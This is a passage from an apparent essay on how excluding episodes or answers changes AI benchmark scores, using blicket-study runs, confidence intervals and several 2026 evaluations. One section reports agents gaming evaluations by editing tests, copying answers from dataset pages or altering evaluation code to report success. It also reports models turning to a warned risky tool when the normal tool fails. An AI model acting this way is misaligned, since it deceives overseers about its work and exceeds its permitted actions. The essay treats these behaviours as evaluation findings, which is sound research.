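Randomness in the agents is a more basic problem. The study ran its models at temperature 1.0, so each model picked its next word at random according to the probabilities it assigned. The random seeds fixed the puzzle but not the model's choices. Base might therefore become eligible on one attempt at a puzzle and not on the next, so whether an episode would be eligible with Base has no single answer.

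If chance works separately for each agent, monotonicity is almost certain to fail. With eligibility rates of 60% and 66%, both agents would be eligible in 0.60 × 0.66 = 39.6% of cases, or about 20 of 50. In about 10 more, only Base would be. The table compares this with the two extremes behind the bounds:

| Expected episodes out of 50 | Always-eligible | Only with Base | Only with CG | Never eligible |
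|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 30 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Separate chance | 20 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Smallest overlap | 13 | 17 | 20 | 0 |

However, separate chance doesn't necessarily bias the comparison. If the puzzles are all equally hard, chance alone determines which of Base's 30 eligible episodes would also have been eligible with CG. Those episodes would be a random sample of the 30, so their expected accuracy would also be 73.3%. The same reasoning applies to CG's eligible episodes, so the expected gap would still be 20.6 points. The groups can distort the comparison only if the agents respond differently to something about the puzzle itself, as A and C do.

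The published errors suggest that every episode in Run 08 began with A and B as the blickets and changed to C, D and E, so the puzzles may have been identical. That makes the extreme values of −15.4 and +61.5 unlikely. The risk would be much greater in a benchmark with more varied tasks.

Even when the puzzles are identical, the score doesn't measure reasoning alone. Each agent's eligible runs are still the ones in which it happened to explore in a certain way, such as persistently or by piling on every object. In its other runs, the same agent may by chance have used a worse strategy. Reasoning-eligible accuracy then measures how often an agent's runs succeed once they are eligible, which is a legitimate quantity but depends on how the agent explored.

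### Is the always-eligible group worth knowing about?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl objects that researchers often study principal strata because the mathematics leads them to, not because anyone wants to know the answer. In *Principal Stratification* (2011), he accepts using the strata to classify people and to approximate effects on a whole population, and he accepts that they are the real subject of some research questions. He rejects restricting every question to effects within a stratum, writing that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions".

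One of his examples is the effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education, apart from any effect through the father's education. Researchers who insist on using principal strata can define this effect only in families where the grandfather's income made no difference to the father's education. Most people who ask about the effect want to know about the other families too.

Someone choosing an agent could object to the always-eligible group in the same way, because they care about all the tasks they will give the agent, not an unidentified subset. The subset also depends on which agents are compared. Aronow and colleagues extended the Zhang and Rubin method to several treatments, and with all three agents in Run 08 the guaranteed overlap shrinks to 50 − 20 − 17 − 7 = 6 episodes. Adding a fourth agent could reduce it to zero. Pearl raises a related worry about medicine, that people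 who follow a treatment during a study may not follow it afterwards.

In *Imagine a Can Opener*, Dawid and Didelez (2012) argue that principal strata are meaningful only in rare cases of "strong functional dependence", and may be inappropriate even then. An agent that can behave differently each time it sees the same puzzle doesn't seem to be one of those cases. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that estimating effects within principal strata relies on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove, and that the role of these effects in decisions is unclear when the stratum is small or empty.

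Defenders reply that researchers sometimes want to know about this group in particular. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, argue that some of these effects are of scientific interest in vaccine research. For example, a vaccine may fail to prevent an infection but still make it milder. To measure that benefit fairly, researchers need to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people who would have been infected either way.

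The disagreement continued in a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. Devan Mehrotra defended principal strata because his team had based the main planned analysis of a landmark HIV vaccine trial on them. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who is in the group, either in the trial or in the next population to get the vaccine.

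Both sides have a point about Run 08. The study's claim that the context graph improves reasoning is naturally read as a claim about episodes in which either agent would get the chance to reason. The always-eligible group is well suited to testing that claim, at least if the episodes differ in some lasting way. But the group is a poor basis for choosing an agent, because it leaves out the benefit of making more episodes eligible.

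Medical researchers seem to have reached a similar view in practice. *Causal Inference for All* (Zhao, Stensrud and Wang, 2026) reports that statisticians widely recommend measuring effects among patients who would survive under either treatment, but that few trials do so. One reason is that these patients are often healthier than the population doctors have to treat. The paper proposes asking two questions about every patient: how the treatments compare while the patient would be alive under either one, and what life is like during any extra time one of them provides.

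Evaluators can ask similar questions about groups of episodes. There are 33 episodes that are eligible with both CG and CG+DB. Assuming monotonicity, CG+DB got between 31 and 33 of them right, so the monitors add between 0 and 6.1 points on these episodes. The monitors also make 10 more episodes eligible. CG+DB got 41 episodes right in total, so it got between 8 and 10 of the extra 10 right.

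## How do benchmark settings shrink the denominator?

Whether an episode is eligible depends on the agent's behavior, but the benchmark's designers decide how much exploring eligibility requires. In the blicket study, they set the switch point, the step budget and the difficulty of the new rule. A small change to one of these can leave only three or four episodes in a reasoning-eligible score.

### Moving the switch point from 3 to 5

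In Run 06, Alderete and colleagues gave each agent 50 episodes with a switch point of 3 and 50 with a switch point of 5. The new rule was the easy one in both sets.

| Run 06 | Base | CG | CG+DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible episodes, switch point 3 | 38 | 34 | 45 |
| Eligible episodes, switch point 5 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Raw accuracy, switch point 3 | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Raw accuracy, switch point 5 | 100% | 90% | 84% |
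| Reasoning-eligible accuracy, switch point 3 | 94.7% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Reasoning-eligible accuracy, switch point 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the later switch, Base explored least, rarely reached the switch, and had perfect raw accuracy, while CG+DB reached it most often and had the lowest. All three agents tied on reasoning-eligible accuracy. The new-rule rate, calculated from the same counts, was far higher for CG+DB, at 38% against 8% for CG and 6% for Base.

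Because agents don't know the switch point, the eligibility rate depends on how often they would have gone past it anyway. If the designers had set the switch point at 50, probably no episode would have been eligible, and the test would have become the ordinary fixed-rule puzzle that every agent solves.

Base answered before the third activation in 9 of 50 episodes with the early switch, and before the fifth in 47 of 50 with the late one. So if the rule doesn't change, about 38 in 50 of its episodes (47 − 9) end with three or four activations. An earlier calibration run, Run 05, also put Base's usual limit at four. The study reports switch points of 3, 5, 7 and 9 but not 4, which might have caught Base in the trap much more often than 3 or 5 did.

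The designers varied the switch point on purpose in Run 06, and they describe the higher value as a filter on how deeply an agent explores. A designer who picks a round number for a step limit may create the same kind of filter without noticing.

### What can three correct answers out of three show?

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* from *n* episodes is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 100%, the part under the root is zero, so three correct answers out of three give an interval of exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against this formula for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

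The exact Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the problem. If Base's true accuracy on eligible episodes is *a*, it gets three out of three with probability *a*³. A 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so the lower limit is the value of *a* at which *a*³ equals 0.025, about 29%. For *n* correct out of *n*, the lower limit is 0.025 to the power 1/*n*.

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and prefer either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared several methods on simulated samples of 10 to 250 items. The textbook formula and the basic bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, were the least accurate, while the Wilson and exact intervals did better. For a perfect score on *n* items,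 the lower Wilson limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84). Ten successes out of ten give a lower limit of 72%, which matches the table of intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of robot training that ran ten trials per task.

These are the lower 95% limits for the three perfect scores, calculated from the published counts:

| Result with switch point 5 | Textbook formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
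|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 3/3 | 100% | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| CG, 4/4 | 100% | 40% | 51% | 48% |
| CG+DB, 19/19 | 100% | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The methods disagree by up to 15 points for Base and hardly at all for CG+DB. On any of the last three, Base could reason poorly and have succeeded by luck. An agent that solves 70% of eligible episodes has a 34% chance of solving all three out of three (0.7³), but only about a 0.1% chance of solving all nineteen out of nineteen.

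The tie is also weak evidence because the test could hardly have found a difference. Base would have needed at least two wrong answers out of three to differ from CG+DB's 19/19 at the 0.05 level in a two-sided Fisher test. To differ from CG's 4/4 at that level, it would have needed to get all three wrong. All three agents are still quite likely to be good at the easy rule, but the evidence for that comes from the runs with a switch point of 3, where each had 75 to 96 eligible episodes.

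All of these intervals treat the episodes as independent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that repeated trials in one condition share a prompt and a game, so such intervals can be too narrow. Resampling whole conditions instead of single trials widened the paper's intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. All blicket episodes at a given setting share a prompt and a type of rule change, so the limits in the table apply only to that setting. An agent's accuracy on other kinds of rule change could lie well outside those limits.

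### How many runs does a usable denominator need?

An evaluator can work out the number of runs in advance:

episodes needed = eligible episodes wanted ÷ eligibility rate

Suppose the aim is 30 eligible episodes per agent. Applying the rates from Run 06 gives these totals, rounded up:

| Runs needed for 30 eligible episodes | Base | CG | CG+DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch point 3 | 40 | 45 | 34 |
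| Switch point 5 | 500 | 375 | 79 |

Alderete and colleagues spent about $807 on the 1,085 episodes of their main series, or 74 cents each. At that price, 500 runs of Base would cost about $370. The whole comparison would cost about $710 with the later switch (954 runs) and $90 with the earlier one (119 runs). These estimates are rough because single episodes cost between $0.17 and $3.16, and CG+DB costs 30% to 50% more than Base for the same step budget.

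The estimate of 500 runs is uncertain because it is based on only 3 eligible episodes in 50. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1.3% to 16.5%, so getting 30 eligible episodes could take anywhere from about 180 to 2,400 runs. Even if the rate is 6%, 500 runs would yield 30 eligible episodes only on average, and would fall short nearly half the time. About 620 runs would give a 90% chance of reaching 30. It is simpler to keep running each agent until it has 30 eligible episodes, which is fair as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on how many were correct.

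Thirty eligible episodes may also be too few. Suppose two agents' true accuracies are 73.3% and 93.9%, the values observed for Base and CG in Run 08. By a standard approximation, an evaluator would need about 60 eligible episodes per agent for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That would take about 100 episodes per agent if 60% were eligible, and about 1,000 if 6% were.

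*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) does a similar calculation for repeated runs of a whole benchmark. If an agent's score typically varies by 1.5 points from run to run, an evaluator needs 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 15 for a 95% chance. A conditional measure adds to this work, because the evaluator has to run every episode but can use only the eligible ones.

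### Cutting the step budget from 75 to 50

Run 08 included a smaller comparison that gave Base and CG+DB 50 steps instead of 75. Base's exactly-N count at 50 steps is calculated from the published totals (9 − 4 = 5).

| Run 08 | Base, 75 steps | Base, 50 steps | CG+DB, 75 steps | CG+DB, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 35/50 (70%) | 17/25 (68%) | 45/50 (90%) | 18/25 (72%) |
| Exactly-N rate | 7/50 (14%) | 5/25 (20%) | 3/50 (6%) | 4/25 (16%) |
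| Reasoning-eligible accuracy | 22/30 (73.3%) | 12/15 (80.0%) | 41/43 (95.3%) | 18/20 (90.0%) |

The extra exactly-N episodes explain only 10 points of CG+DB's 18-point fall in raw accuracy, although Alderete and colleagues attribute the fall to them and not to worse reasoning. Wrong answers in eligible episodes account for another 4 points (from 2/50 to 2/25), and the isolated pre-switch failure accounts for the other 4. In one of the two eligible failures, the agent named the wrong type of rule, which didn't happen at 75 steps.

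The claim that reasoning held up rests on a *p*-value of 0.586 for the change from 95.3% to 90.0%. This is weak support, because a comparison this small could detect only a very large decline. CG+DB would have had to fall to 15/20 (75%) for Fisher's test to reach the 0.05 level (*p* = 0.03; at 16/20, *p* = 0.07). The exact confidence interval for 18/20 runs from 68% to 99%. A score-based interval for the change, which suits small samples, runs from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 26.

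The rise in exactly-N episodes could also be chance (two-sided *p* = 0.21, calculated from the counts), and so could the fall in raw accuracy (*p* = 0.09). The paper's explanation is that a shorter budget gives the rule-change monitor less time to fire before the agent answers. But the task description printed in the paper doesn't mention a step limit. Unless the agents learned of the limit some other way, a shorter budget can't have made them answer sooner. It could only have cut off episodes still running at step 50, but in all four of these exactly-N episodes the agent had submitted an answer, "A and B".

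Step budgets have clearer effects in larger tests. *WorldBench* (2026), a set of 1,600 tasks in several languages, tested six models with limits of 10 to 50 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 38.4 to 49.5, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled its score, from 6.1 to 13.7. Most of the gain came by step 30, and the models' ranking never changed. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, found a similar plateau. Success improved when the limit went from 5 tool calls to 10 but hardly at all from 10 to 15, and far fewer episodes ended at the limit. A designer who finds the plateau first can set the budget there so that fewer episodes end unfinished.

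Some comparisons between models depend on the turn limit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding successful attempts. The trained models did much better when they had many turns, but their lead shrank as the limit tightened, and on some tasks they fell behind. One possible reason was that a tight limit made many tasks impossible for any agent. To check this, the researchers estimated the best success rate achievable within each limit, and found that the trained models had no clear lead even where there was plenty of room to improve. Their other experiments suggest that training mainly helped the models recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns.

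The ways agents fail can also change while their overall score stays about the same. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) studied agents that search a memory of past conversations, and repeated runs that had ended after exactly two searches with a higher step limit. Final accuracy stayed close to the same, but the mix of failure types changed substantially. An evaluator who excludes one type of failure would therefore have seen the denominator change.

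### When the new rule is too easy

The third setting, the difficulty of the new rule, affects how well the eligible episodes can distinguish between agents. In the pooled runs with the easy rule, Base got 79 of 81 eligible episodes right, so even a perfect agent could have beaten it by only 2.5 percentage points. By the same approximation as before, an evaluator would need nearly 400 eligible episodes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

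*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined showed signs of saturation. The blicket runs show that the same episodes can be saturated on one denominator and not on another. With the easy rule, the agents were up to 12 points apart on raw accuracy but nearly tied on reasoning-eligible accuracy, which excludes the predetermined episodes.

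Alderete and colleagues responded by making the rule harder. In Run 07 they tried three conjunctive rules: C and D; A and C; and C, D and E. They chose the last for Run 08 because it brought Base below the ceiling. Adjusting the difficulty after a pilot is normal practice, since a large comparison is pointless if every agent will pass. But the pilot also showed that this rule favored the complete system, so readers can't tell which finding mattered more in choosing it. The 20.6-point gain from the context graph in Run 08 was measured on that rule alone.

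In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) suggests that researchers keep these reasons apart by writing down the rule for adjusting difficulty before they run the pilot. For example, they might commit to switching to harder items if accuracy exceeds 90%. The decision then depends on how high the scores are, not on which agent is ahead.

### A measure adopted after the results were in

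Alderete and colleagues say the reasoning-eligible measure was "not specified a priori". They devised it after noticing the exactly-N failures in Run 04, then made it their main measure and applied it to every run, including the two they had already seen.

In Run 04, the context graph (CG) got 21 of 30 episodes right and Base got 28, a significant difference by a two-sided Fisher test (*p* = 0.04, calculated from the counts). This unfavorable result disappeared on the new measure, where the two agents tied with perfect scores (20/20 for CG and 24/24 for Base). *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-writing system, warns that after a disappointing result, researchers may change the system, the scoring or the exclusion rules until a better one appears. There is no sign that the blicket team did this deliberately. The argument for setting exactly-N episodes aside would be just as good if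 it had hurt their product, and in Run 04 the change produced only a tie.

A choice like this affects what a *p*-value means. When the agents are equally good, a *p*-value below 0.05 should occur by chance at most 5% of the time, but only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose they had four possible measures and would have reported whichever looked best. If the measures were independent, at least one would give a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The figure would be lower for measures that share most of their episodes, as these do, but still above 5%. The same problem arises if the researchers try only one measure but would have chosen a different one had the data been different.

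Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change a result in a simulated study of *anchoring*, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 defensible combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Experiments with AI agents are especially vulnerable to this problem because another attempt costs so little. The blicket team's full program of 23 runs and 2,541 episodes cost about $1,950. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments have a greater need for a plan registered in advance, because cost no longer discourages researchers from searching for a result. This responds to some economists' argument that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar, since anyone can run it again.

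The later runs partly fix this problem. The new measure was in place by Run 06, where it showed no real difference between the agents with a switch point of 3. Run 08 also used fresh episodes, so the choice made after Run 04 doesn't bias its *p*-value of 0.038 for the context graph. Runs 03 and 04 can't support the measure in the same way because it came from them, and they supply 60 of the 110 episodes per agent in the pooled results.

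The paper describes Runs 04 and 06 as pre-registered but doesn't say whether Run 08 was, so readers can't check whether reasoning-eligible accuracy was the planned main measure for the study's most important comparison. The team also kept refining the graph, the monitors and the benchmark throughout the series, and acknowledges that this could have fitted the agents to the test. They point to the size of the effects and to the stochastic and order-sensitive conditions, where similar efforts produced no reliable gain. That is reasonable evidence against the idea that enough tuning will improve any score, but tuning could still explain the gain in this one condition.

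*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter check. Researchers register their full analysis, then repeat it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned anything to that model. For the blicket task, they would have to register the switch point, the step budget and the new rule as well as the measure. It would also be better to register the number of eligible episodes rather than the number of runs, since a new model may stop exploring at a different point from Sonnet 4.5.

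## What happens when other evaluations drop episodes?

Outside the blicket study, dropping episodes has changed scores by as little as a fraction of a point and as much as 99.8 points. Rankings mostly stay the same when evaluators drop the same tasks for every model. They are more likely to change when a model's behavior determines which of its answers count, for example when it declines a question or hits a length limit before finishing. Sometimes what gets dropped depends on which models the evaluator has tested, so testing a new model can change an old model's score.

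### Removing faulty tasks

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the airline part of τ-Bench. In these tasks, the agent deals with a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grader.

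The researchers measured the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five, averaged over the tasks. Across 13 agents, the average was 20.8% with all 50 tasks and 40.0% with only the 25 sound ones. Almost all of that increase comes from dividing by fewer tasks. The published averages imply that each agent earned, on average, credit equal to 10.4 tasks on the full set (20.8% of 50) and 10.0 on the sound set (40.0% of 25). The faulty tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4, so removing them could do little to change the agents' ranking.

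This kind of removal is usually safe, but someone has to decide which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had separately audited the same benchmark, and the two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Of the other nine, Kirgis and colleagues rejected five and Amazon rejected four. Two language models that applied a written procedure for finding faults flagged far more tasks, 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing every task GPT-5 flagged would have left 15.

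The audit also started with tasks that agents almost never solved or that stronger agents failed more often, and its written procedure skipped any run the grader had passed. It could therefore find tasks where the grader fails good work, but not tasks where it passes bad work. This benchmark has both kinds, since an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks. Some of the tasks that agent passed may be among the 25 that the audit kept, where they would inflate the new score.

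### Keeping tasks that no honest agent can pass

Evaluators can use impossible tasks to catch dishonest agents, though not to rank honest ones. ImpossibleBench does this with coding tasks whose written specification conflicts with the tests (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*). An agent that follows the specification fails, so one that passes must have gone against it, perhaps by editing the tests or writing code just to satisfy them. The designers compare the results with scores on the original, solvable tasks.

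Agents take such shortcuts on ordinary benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents copied answers from a benchmark's dataset page, found a bug fix in a later version of the code, or changed the evaluation code to report success. On a solvable task, a reader can't tell these shortcuts from honest passes by the score alone.

A wrong answer key can be similarly useful, because a model that gives the same wrong answer may have memorized the key. This evidence is weaker, though, because models can make the same mistake for other reasons. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules. The key to one question, about preventing repeat attacks of rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Eight models gave the outdated answer and got credit for it, while 19 gave the current answer and lost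 a mark. The eight had probably learned the old rule from the medical literature, not from the key.

Qi and colleagues tested models on simulated biology, chemistry and cybersecurity jobs, giving them a normal tool and a risky tool that came with a warning. In one version, the normal tool worked after a retry. In another, it failed permanently, so no model could finish the job. Permanent failure increased use of the risky tool in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario and reduced it in none. An evaluator who dropped every episode that no model could complete would have missed this finding. The rates may overstate how often models would use the risky tool elsewhere, because the test gave them no way to give up. A model that stopped calling tools was asked to continue.

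### Scoring only readable answers

The way a model formats an answer often determines whether it counts, because scoring programs can't read every format. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In one task, models identify the type of weakness behind each of 1,000 software vulnerabilities, and the official score leaves out unreadable answers. Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, both correct, so it scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong lowers its score to 0.2%.

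Neither the raw score nor the conditional score is a good estimate of what the model can do. When the researchers reran the test with standardized prompts, settings and answer reading, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. The raw score was 70.7 points below that, and the conditional score was 29.1 points above it. The conditional score is closer but still nearly worthless, because the exact 95% confidence interval for two correct answers out of two runs from 16% to 100%.

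The same problem affected nine of the ten models in a task on rating the severity of vulnerabilities. Giving unreadable ratings the worst possible mark, instead of leaving them out, lowered those models' scores by a median of 55.9 points and a maximum of 85.4.

An unreadable answer can also be the evaluator's fault. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the scoring program found matching letters in the error messages. Dropping the failed requests would have left nothing to score, so the model had to be retested. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

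Berriche and colleagues checked all eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test formatting. In that situation, the best remedy for unreadable answers is to fix the scoring and, where necessary, run the test again. The case for counting them as wrong is stronger when a benchmark is meant to test formatting, since software that needs an answer in a fixed format can't use any other.

### Scoring only valid answers

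A few invalid answers can matter when models' scores are close. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 2,492 multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling based on a person's time of birth. The answer key came from a language model, so the scores measure agreement with that key.

The table shows the top three models under three ways of treating invalid (empty or unusable) answers. Li and Huang report the first two percentage columns. The number of invalid answers and the last column are calculated from those percentages. The last column gives each invalid answer a quarter of a mark, the average from guessing among four options.

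| Model | Invalid answers | Counted as wrong | Left out | Counted as guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 124 | 75.6% | 79.5% | (1,883 + 31)/2,492 = 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 6 | 75.1% | 75.3% | (1,871 + 1.5)/2,492 = 75.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 149 | 74.8% | 79.6% | (1,865 + 37.25)/2,492 = 76.3% |

Each rule produces a different order. Qwen is last if invalid answers count as wrong, first if they are left out, and second if they count as guesses. The original order was already uncertain, because Li and Huang found no significant differences among these three models on the full set of 3,000 questions from which they drew the 2,492. But leaving out invalid answers also widens the gap between GLM and Qwen, turning GLM's lead of 0.2 points into a deficit of 4.3.

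The invalid answers were also not spread randomly across the questions. Of the 306 from all six models, 258 were to questions about interpreting a particular person's chart, and every model scored lower on these than on questions about general rules. Leaving out the invalid answers therefore made the exam slightly easier for Kimi and Qwen. Restoring the original mix of the two question types lowers both scores by only about half a point, to a calculated 79.0% for Kimi and 79.2% for Qwen. This adjustment can't correct for differences within each type, where the invalid answers may have fallen on the hardest questions.

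It isn't clear that the models were to blame. Kimi, GLM and Qwen ran through a mix of outside services, and Li and Huang warn that the alternative score depends on whether a request got through. They present this score as a check on their results, not as a replacement ranking.

### Dropping answers that ran out of room

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on puzzles in which arguments defeat or support one another. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and nothing for an answer cut off at the length limit. The paper then compared the original and trained versions on other tests, including three that require long answers.

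| Test | Gain on all questions | Gain where both versions finished | Answers cut off, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.4 points | 1.9 points | 6.6%, 1.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.3 points | 2.1 points | 13.5%, 6.6% |
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 2.6 points | 1.1 points | 11.6%, 7.1% |

Dropping unfinished answers removes more than half of each gain. For GPQA Diamond and BBEH, the confidence interval for the remaining gain includes zero. The two columns of gains aren't perfectly comparable because the first averages three runs of the trained model and the second uses only one.

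When either version of the model is cut off before finishing an answer, dropping that question for both is fairer than dropping only the unfinished answer, because both are then scored on the same questions. But this also removes the questions on which the trained model improved by finishing its answer. Deveci and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to these questions, where the trained model was cut off less often.

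Someone who plans to use the model with the same length limit benefits from the full 5.4 points on GPQA Diamond. But the 1.9 points are better evidence of whether the training improved the model's reasoning, though reaching an answer in fewer steps can also be a form of better reasoning.

Excluding responses that lack an answer can also reverse a comparison when no response was cut off. On the ArgGYM puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro at its medium reasoning setting left out the required answer section in 10.2% of its responses. It solved 34.5% of all puzzles, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at its high setting solved 35.1%. Counting only responses with an answer section, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 38.4% to 35.3%. Either difference could be due to chance. The paper uses the percentage of all puzzles solved as its main score because it treats giving a usable answer as part of the task.

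### Dropping runs that hit a limit on calls

Excluding even a few episodes can change a narrow result. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues had models fill in records such as tax reports and medical claims, and measured how often the records misstated the facts. They excluded 25 episodes in which GLM-5.3 used up its limit of 12 calls, but kept six unfinished episodes from two DeepSeek models and counted them as containing no misstatement. They had set one rule for GLM-5.3 and another for the six models they had processed earlier.

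They then applied each rule to every model. When they counted GLM-5.3's 25 episodes the same way as DeepSeek's, two increases in misstatements disappeared. Both results came from the medical claims scenario, where the study had excluded only three of GLM-5.3's episodes, so at most three episodes account for this. When they instead excluded the six DeepSeek episodes, one confidence interval widened to include zero.

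The study's three main comparisons held under either rule, as expected given that it excluded only 88 of its 39,165 planned episodes (0.2%) for any reason. Each of the three results that changed was a comparison within a single model and scenario, where a few episodes affect the result much more.

### Scoring only attempted questions

A model that admits it doesn't know an answer may be more useful than one that guesses. Some evaluations therefore report accuracy on only the questions a model attempts, excluding those it declines. Epstein reports both this measure and ordinary accuracy for the 28 models in AusClinBench.

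Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model, got 75 of 137 questions right (54.7%) and declined 28. On the 109 it attempted, its accuracy was 68.8%. Kimi K2.6 got 84 of 136 right (61.8%) and declined 20, for an accuracy of 72.4% on the 116 it attempted. (The counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

Kimi K2.6 rises from 19th to 15th among the 25 models that Epstein ran through the same service, passing four models that declined less often. With so few questions, the intervals around these scores are wide, so the ranks mean little. Haiku's results need more caution because Epstein tested it through a different service, whose instructions may have affected how often it declined.

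Attempted-only accuracy makes sense for a product that sends every declined question to a person. But a model can raise its score by answering only the questions it is likely to get right, and a single correct answer with everything else declined gives 100%. A model that declines everything gets a perfect 0% on Epstein's main safety measure, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly without declining. Haiku also did well on that measure, with a rate of 24.8%, lower than that of ten models with higher ordinary accuracy. Nobody checked whether the declines were appropriate, so it isn't known whether Haiku declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong or simply declined more often.

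Epstein was stricter about unexplained blanks and left Qwen 3.8 27B out altogether. The model returned 67 empty replies out of 284, so any score would have come from a biased subset of the questions.

### When other models determine which questions count

The first version of AusClinBench excluded any question that no tested model could answer, either unaided or with the relevant rule supplied. Epstein treated such questions as unclear rather than hard. The first ten models ran in July 2026 and fifteen more in September. Some of the September models answered questions that all ten July models had failed, so those questions returned to the benchmark and counted against every July model.

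The July scores moved by up to about 1.4 points. Part of that change came from two billing questions that Epstein repaired at the same time, and the two causes can't be separated using the stored files. On a benchmark this small, even one returning question visibly changes a score. A model with 109 correct answers out of 136 would fall from 80.1% to 79.6% (109/137) if it missed the returning question.

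Adding excluded questions back can't change the order of the old models, because all of them got those questions wrong. It slightly narrows the gaps between them and gives credit to the new models that solved the questions. By October, at least one model had correctly answered each of the 142 questions, so the exclusion rule no longer removed any. One question remained for all models only because two of 27 got it right when shown the relevant rule. No model got it right unaided.

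The number of models that pass a question is also a poor guide to whether it is faulty. All 28 models failed a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation when they worked unaided, and 25 gave the old recommendation. All 28 answered correctly once they saw the new one, so the question was clear and the failures reflected a real gap in their knowledge. The rheumatic fever question had the wrong key, but the exclusion rule could not have removed it because eight models were marked correct.

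Evaluators sometimes drop questions that are too easy instead. Li and Huang cut their set of Bazi questions from 3,000 to 2,492. All six models had answered 477 of the 508 removed questions correctly. Without those 508, every model's score fell by 3.9 to 5.9 points, and the ranking stayed the same. The gap between the first and last models widened from 10.4 points to 12.4.

Deleting more questions would have removed useful evidence. In simulations, Li and Huang deleted more of the questions that five of the six models had answered correctly, which separate one model from the rest. The number of model pairs with a significant difference fell from 11 of 15 to 8 or 6, depending on the deletion rule.

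The shorter benchmark would also miss any failures by a seventh model on the 477 unanimous questions. Li and Huang acknowledge that choosing questions this way can preserve weaknesses particular to the models tested, and they keep the results on all 3,000 questions as the reference.

Tests for suspicious questions also depend on which models are used. Hu and colleagues flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.79% of the questions with one family of models and 28.13% with a mixture. They recommend using the flags only to guide human review, which is sensible because automatically deleting the flagged questions would have produced two very different benchmarks.

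### Which exclusions reversed an order?

All the clear reversals came from exclusions that depended on the model's own answers. The table shows the change caused by leaving episodes out, and some entries are calculated from the published figures.

| What was left out | What determined it | Change in score | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty airline tasks (Kirgis and colleagues) | The tasks | Average up 19.2 points | Little room for one |
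| Unreadable answers (Berriche and colleagues) | The model and the scoring program | Up to 99.8 points | Gemma-4 reaches a score no model can beat |
| Invalid answers (Li and Huang) | The model or the service running it | Up 0 to 4.8 points | Top three change places |
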